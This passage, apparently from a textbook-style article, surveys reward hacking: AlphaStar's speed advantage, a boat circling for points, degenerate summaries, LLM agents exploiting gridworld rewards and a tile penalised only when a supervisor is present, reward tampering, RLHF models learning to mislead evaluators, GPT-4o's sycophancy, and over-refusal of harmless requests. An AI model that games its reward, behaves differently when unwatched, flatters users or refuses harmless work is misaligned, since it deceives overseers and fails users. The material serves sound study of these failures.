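These remedies had limits. Rewarding the policy for following human strategies all the time, instead of a quarter of the time, kept it closer to human openings but made it improve much more slowly. And for a while, AlphaStar's main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, before any aircraft had appeared. It had overfitted to a strong exploiter in the league that was combining a wall with aircraft at the time.

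### Results against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against players who had agreed to take part. The final agents played 30 games with each race, winning 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg against mostly very strong opponents. They were rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The matchmaking system chose the opponents, who did not know whom they were facing. A person who played the same agent ten times in a row might find a mistake in the third game and exploit it in the other seven.

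Some games suggest that such mistakes existed. In January 2019, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat a prototype in a live match by repeatedly landing small raiding parties, which kept its army marching back and forth across the map. The final version lost a game after a human player hid a worker. Han and colleagues, who studied the recording, concluded that AlphaStar tends to ignore a unit it can no longer see. Other agents on Battle.net trapped their own units behind their buildings. In the earlier matches, DeepMind had used a different agent for each game, and Irpan reported that several of his friends wanted to see a professional play a long series against a single agent.

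### The dispute over speed

In those earlier matches, in December 2018, AlphaStar prototypes beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Komincz, 5–0 each. The prototypes could see all visible parts of the map at once, without moving a camera. They averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with Komincz's 390, and DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after publishing this explanation, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

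In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the recordings and found the average action rates misleading. Komincz was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle. Professionals in other matches usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute during combat, but AlphaStar needed bursts of nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy, in every win against Komincz. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that useful actions were surprisingly hard to separate from wasted ones.

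Imitation may have contributed to the problem. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an argument that the policy learned pointless clicks from human replays, so DeepMind had to set a generous limit on its actions. In a battle, the policy could use that whole limit for useful actions. This argument is a critic's reconstruction of what happened inside the project.

For the Battle.net games, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Wünsch, by then a member of the team, judged the conditions fair. In tests, halving the limit hardly changed AlphaStar's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but the rating unexpectedly fell to 1,411 when the limit was doubled and to 1,392 when it was removed. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents spent their training refining their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. A member of the project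 told the games site Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits, agents would often favour a single unit and win with one perfectly executed attack. DeepMind wanted strategic play, but winning by speed earned the same reward as winning by strategy, so DeepMind had to restrict the actions themselves.

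## How do trained agents exploit an imperfect reward?

StarCraft's rules decide who has won, but for most tasks designers have to reward a proxy. An exploit typically takes hold in four steps:

1. The designers choose a proxy that rises as the work gets better, judging by behaviour they have seen or can imagine.
2. On ordinary behaviour, the proxy and the goal agree, so early training improves both.
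3. The update depends only on the score, so training reinforces an exploit like any other success.
4. Once the policy happens to try an exploit, the high score makes it more frequent. More attempts then contain it, and it crowds out honest behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three ways of doing a task.

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
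| Honest and mediocre | 4 | 4 | 90% |
| Honest and good | 8 | 8 | 9.9% |
| Exploit | 0 | 10 | 0.1% |

If each round of training doubles a behaviour's odds against another for every two points of extra proxy reward, then each round multiplies the odds of good work against mediocre work by 4 and the odds of the exploit against mediocre work by 8.

| Round | Mediocre | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
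|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 4.40 | 4.39 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 81.8% | 6.6% | 7.67 | 7.01 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 60.7% | 39.2% | 8.78 | 4.86 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 8.8% | 91.2% | 9.82 | 0.71 |

The proxy reward rises in every round, but the true value peaks at round 3 and then falls far below its starting value. Checking the proxy beforehand would have given little warning of this, because its correlation with the true value under the starting policy is 0.97.

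Making the exploit a thousand times rarer at the start would delay it by only about ten rounds, because its odds relative to good work double each round. That calculation uses exact averages, but real training uses samples. A batch of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Poor exploration, one of the causes of sample inefficiency, can therefore also keep the model from finding an exploit.

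The policy in each later row of the table is also the best policy under a KL penalty of some strength β. For round 3, β is about 0.96, and for round 10 it is about 0.29. A penalty of the right strength would keep the policy near its peak true value, but the designers would need some way to measure true value to find that strength.

### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players generally try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they included the game in an internal benchmark because they expected the score to reflect finishing the race.

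The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaped reward that changed which policy was best. The boat earned the reward again on every circuit. Designers can avoid this by giving every position a value and rewarding only the change in that value, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall.

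Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. They also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### Training on automatic text scores

The same problem can arise when the reward is an automatic score for text. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on a variant of BLEU for single sentences. The variant computes the share of the model's sequences of one to four tokens that match the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences that match the model's output. The reward is the lower of the two, so a translation cannot score well just by being very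 short or very long.

In English-to-French translation, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6, and their average score went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google's team gave three possible reasons for the lack of improvement: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what people value. BLEU rose without a detectable benefit, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, so it is not a clear case of reward hacking. The team was doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on Google's own production data.

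In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles and rewarded it with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10, and the ratings clearly declined.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
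| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One summary of a motor-racing story ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary. The fragments shared words with the reference summary, and the reward did not require complete sentences. When Paulus and colleagues used a different version of ROUGE as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

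Training with both imitation and reinforcement learning objectives produced the best summaries, although they scored lower on ROUGE than those from reinforcement learning alone. The imitation objective kept the output close to normal prose, much as a KL penalty does in RLHF. This made the flaw in ROUGE harder to exploit but did not remove it.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when designers could be certain that raising a proxy would never lower the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

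J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies equally when the true reward favors one of them.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

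That second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a lower proxy value, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9. The proxy gives equal scores to cleaning the attic alone and cleaning both rooms, which differ in true value, so a slightly lower chance of cleaning the attic is enough to make it rank the better policy below the worse one.

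The same argument works whenever two policies tie under one reward but not the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, and neither reward is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward, but a neural network can adjust its probabilities almost continuously.

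The theorem rules out a guarantee against reward hacking, but it does not show that reward hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues' definition, which they call "arguably too strict", also counts harmless reversals. For example, a policy that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true value, but training on dishwashing is very unlikely to find it.

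Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, calling such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the starting policy. The worked example above qualifies, since always using the exploit has a true value of 0 and the starting policy has 4.39. This definition ignores harmless reversals, but it also excludes a policy that exploits its reward and still has a higher true value than the starting policy.

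### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID outbreak response, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one covered only part of the road. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured the true reward separately.

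In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the policy switched to a different strategy.

The clearest switch in behaviour came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average speed but lengthened the commute for passengers in the stopped car.

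Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Longer training on one Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward, then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More accurate infection data in the COVID one had a similar but smaller effect.

Some of these results depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward included a political penalty that the proxy left out. The larger insulin policies reduced the patient's health risk but cost more, and many patients would prefer them. The traffic result is less open to this objection, because drivers don't want to be stuck on a slip road.

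Greater capability did not always cause trouble. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy paid for surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive without playing.)

The sudden drops make exploits hard to predict from smaller models. Pan and colleagues tried to detect exploits by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. Reward hacking also occurred with proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward. Only one of the proxies they tested had a negative correlation.

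### Language models in the gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduces a set of tiny worlds in which an agent moves around a grid, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. One of them, Boat Race, is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent should go clockwise around a square track with four arrow tiles. It loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow tile in the right direction.

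A lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps. Both average half a point per step, so the exploit scores no better than laps, but it is much easier to discover. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a network with just 15,749 parameters finds the exploit unaided.

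In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth on one arrow. Training created a gap between the reward and the hidden score that the untrained models didn't have. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged about −24 on the reward and −23 on the hidden score before training, and about +22 and 0 afterward. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on the hidden score.

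Training still raised the hidden score by about 23 points, but the model remained far short of the goal. Under the looser definition, with the untrained model as the starting policy, this would not count as reward hacking.

In another world, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about +25 on the reward and +10 on the hidden score in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on both, at about +40 and +25, but the gap was still about 15 points.

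Çağatan and Zhao then tried several changes to the training:

- Giving credit to individual steps did not change the result.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

They conclude that the models understand the grid well enough to find a nearby reward at once, and then stop looking for alternatives. That could explain Boat Race, where laps earn as much reward as the exploit. It is less convincing for the supervisor task, because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is away, and a model that explored better would only confirm that. Preventing the shortcut requires changing the reward or restraining the policy by some other means.

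The study also tested larger models without further training. These results are harder to interpret because the prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, so a low hidden score may only mean that the model guessed the task wrong. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before acting worked out without being told that it should complete laps, and it scored 48.

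### Tampering with the reward and learning the wrong goal

The boat in CoastRunners exploited a scoring rule without changing it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use *reward tampering* for cases where an agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. The agent might change the scoring program. For instance, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The agent might instead change the information that the program receives. In one of the gridworlds, an agent that should water tomatoes can use a bucket to make every plant look watered.

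Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, which is consistent with defining reward hacking broadly as exploiting a flaw in the reward. Separating tampering from other reward hacking still matters in practice, because an agent that can edit the scoring rule or its inputs can tamper even when the rule is perfectly written.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Going to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, so the agent could not tell from the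 reward which goal was intended.

The reward an agent receives when it fails helps distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. The circling boat earned a very high score, while the CoinRun agent that missed the coin earned nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in the same system. It also classes tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, so the terminology is not settled.

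The remedies also differ, since fixing the problem in CoastRunners required a different reward, while in CoinRun it required only more varied training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

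## What goes wrong when human approval is the reward?

A person watching the CoastRunners boat would have seen at once that it was not racing, but reinforcement learning needs too many attempts for people to judge them all. If a run takes one million episodes and a person spends a minute on each, judging them takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. So people judge a small sample, and a reward model, a network trained on their judgements, scores the rest. Developers need this proxy because training is sample-inefficient. If it took only 5,000 episodes, one person could judge them all in about two weeks.

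When human approval is the reward, the reward model may mispredict what people would approve of, or people may approve of bad work. Collecting more human comparisons can correct the first problem but not the second.

### Judging less than 1% of the attempts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that human judgments of a small sample of a policy's behavior could be enough to train it. They trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. The team kept retraining a reward model on these comparisons while the policy trained on the model's scores. People judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

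With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human judgement worked better than the game's own score under a similar training method. Random exploration rarely gets a policy past another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

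OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 judgements. The judgements took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The same announcement describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved, so even a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

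Christiano and colleagues found a different failure in a Pong experiment where they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program made the comparisons using the game's score, in place of people. The reward model learned that losing points was bad but not that scoring them was good, and some policies played endless rallies. The comparisons were accurate, but they covered only early play. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely prevents this, because the reward model then learns from the behaviour it has to evaluate.

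### From robots to summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, with at most one human judgement for every 33 episodes. The team called the resulting summarisers "smart copiers". Without example summaries to imitate, the policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Evaluators preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries.

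Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's news summaries and found 29 accurate, compared with 20 of 30 from a policy that had learned from example summaries before reinforcement learning. But accuracy doesn't explain why people preferred copied text to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some evaluators checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, which would have rewarded the policy for copying.

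In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore put more work into the human judgements. They trained the evaluators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which took thousands of hours of human work.

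People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a policy ten times that size trained only by imitation. It was about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, or about 65% after correction for its longer summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize policies against the reward model. They trained a series of policies against an early version of it, varying the strength of the KL penalty. As the policies moved further from the starting model, people liked the summaries more at first, then less and less. Eventually, people tended to like summaries less when the reward model scored them higher.

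One of the most heavily optimised policies wrote summaries that any evaluator would recognise as bad. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of unrelated posts used the same odd phrases and misspellings, though they still roughly matched the posts. The policy had moved so far from ordinary summaries that the reward model's scores were no longer a reliable measure of quality.

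### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was trained from GPT-3. At the largest size, people preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

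Training on approval also made the answers more accurate in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But the reward models were imprecise, predicting the preferences of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. They could hardly have done much better, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The instructions also changed during the project, so that contractors put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues describe truthfulness and harmlessness as what they really cared about, so even a perfect prediction of the training judgements would have been only a proxy for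 their goal.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had shown that optimisation can go too far, but measuring the effect precisely would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. The experiment had three steps:

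1. The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better.
2. They trained proxy reward models on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised policies against a proxy and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They defined the distance a policy had moved, d, as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

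They optimised in two ways. The simpler is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no weights, but it does change which answers the user sees. An answer that beats a fraction u of all answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

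The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where the starting policy scores 0, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement turns into a decline.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67 and returns to zero at twice that distance.

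| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. Beyond n = 43, increasing n leads to selected answers that score higher on the proxy but are worse on average. By about n = 180,000, the selected answer is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

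For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted best:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm grows slowly, so the decline is more gradual. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so if quality peaks after 1,000 updates, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone after about 2,700. The formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

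Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

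Random errors in the reward model cannot by themselves explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. For an answer with proxy score s, the expected true quality is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, choosing higher proxy scores still raises true quality, but only by half the apparent gain.

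Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose that longer answers are always better in that data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Its scores are reasonable until the policy writes answers longer than any in that data, where extra length may make them worse.

The results support this explanation. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. By contrast, a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more, so the effect of capability seems to depend on the task. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and warn that their curves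 may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

The curves also suggest how much fresh feedback could help. Suppose that developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived it from the fitted curve but did not test it, and the formula must break down once the rounds become very short.

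The experiment measured only the difference between the proxy's scores and the gold model's. People can also misjudge what is good, as in the robot hand example, but the experiment could not measure those mistakes because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

In RLHF, unlike in AlphaStar, the KL penalty has to limit the damage from errors in the reward, and it does prevent the worst results. Without it, Ziegler and colleagues' policy for writing cheerful text produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" But the penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the text, so it penalizes a real improvement as much as an equally unusual exploit.

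A KL penalty can keep text fluent even when a policy learns the wrong goal, as a bug in the same project showed. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to produce the text that people would rate lowest while staying close to natural language. Evaluators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

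In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting policy, but it didn't change the gold score at a given distance from that policy. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

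Stopping training early can still keep most of the improvement and avoid the decline. But the proxy score keeps rising after actual quality peaks, so developers need another measure, such as fresh human judgements, to find the peak.

### When a small distance is not safe

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a policy very close to its starting point can do much harm depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

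If the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model without improving in true quality. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer that receives a proxy reward that is vastly too high.

A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by giving answers worth at least t points with probability 10/t. The KL divergence this requires depends on how likely such answers were under the initial policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where that initial probability is 1/t², with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

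| Reward of the rare answer (t) | How often the policy gives it | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the tail is heavy, the penalty for an exploit shrinks as the exploit gets rarer and more extreme. If the tail is light, the penalty stays near 10 however extreme the answer is, so it works as intended. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality without limit. But they note that quality and error are probably not independent in practice. Gao and colleagues' falling curves also suggest that these assumptions don't all hold, because the true quality would not fall if they did.

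Kwa and colleagues then tested whether scores from two open reward models were heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores and found one that scored about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Writing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

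The KL penalty does not rule out this failure, but researchers have not observed it in RLHF. Training might not find such an exploit even if it existed. In the last row of the table, the starting policy gives the rare answer once in a trillion attempts, so a run of 2 million episodes would almost certainly never include it. Capping the reward would also prevent the problem, but it would not prevent more ordinary over-optimisation, which doesn't need enormous errors.

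### What approval teaches

Some of the habits that RLHF produces come from the reward model, and others come from the people whose judgments it imitates. Excessive length comes partly from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then had others compare the two versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of their largest policy's advantage over imitation. Gao and colleagues also saw policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

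A more serious problem arises when a wrong answer persuades people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programming problems.

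Nobody had trained the models to mislead. If evaluators miss some kinds of error, answers with those errors earn more reward than answers with obvious errors, and the policy gradient makes the errors they miss more common. Evaluators would presumably catch more mistakes if they had more time, but that would make each judgement more expensive, which was the original problem.

Rewarding approval can also train a model to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert identifies it as a prominent way current RLHF methods work against users' interests. The best-known case involved a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

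On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with nearly anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to this account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

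OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out if it has learned to please them, because their answers measure the same approval that training increased.

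Some chatbot faults have causes other than over-optimisation. In 2023, users blamed "too much RLHF" when some models refused harmless requests. Llama 2's chat model, for example, would not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Lambert argues that the training method was not the only cause. Refusals can also come from the developers' guidelines for data, the instructions given to the deployed model and separate safety filters. If a reward model accurately learns an overcautious guideline, the resulting refusals are caused by the guideline.

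### Are reward models becoming harder to fool?

One way to test a reward model is to give it a sound answer and a flawed but attractive one and see which scores higher. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test of this kind with 1,203 pairs of answers. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single deliberate flaw, and law students checked the results. The two versions are almost the same length on average, so a reward model cannot pass or fail just by favouring longer text. The other pairs come from an existing benchmark and include off-topic answers and polished writing that hides mistakes.

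Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. The models rated the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but every model scored below 70% in at least one category. One of the weakest categories involved removing appropriate warnings and qualifications from an answer. One model with 3 billion parameters rated the sound answer higher in only 21% of these pairs, although it scored 74% overall, so training a policy against it would reward false confidence.

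The largest reward model scored 79.9%, below two models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared reward models that differed only in size, because the open models also differ in developer and training data.

On chat questions in the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, seven of the eight reward models preferred the worse answer more than two-thirds of the time. A reward model's average accuracy can therefore hide weaknesses that a policy would learn to exploit.

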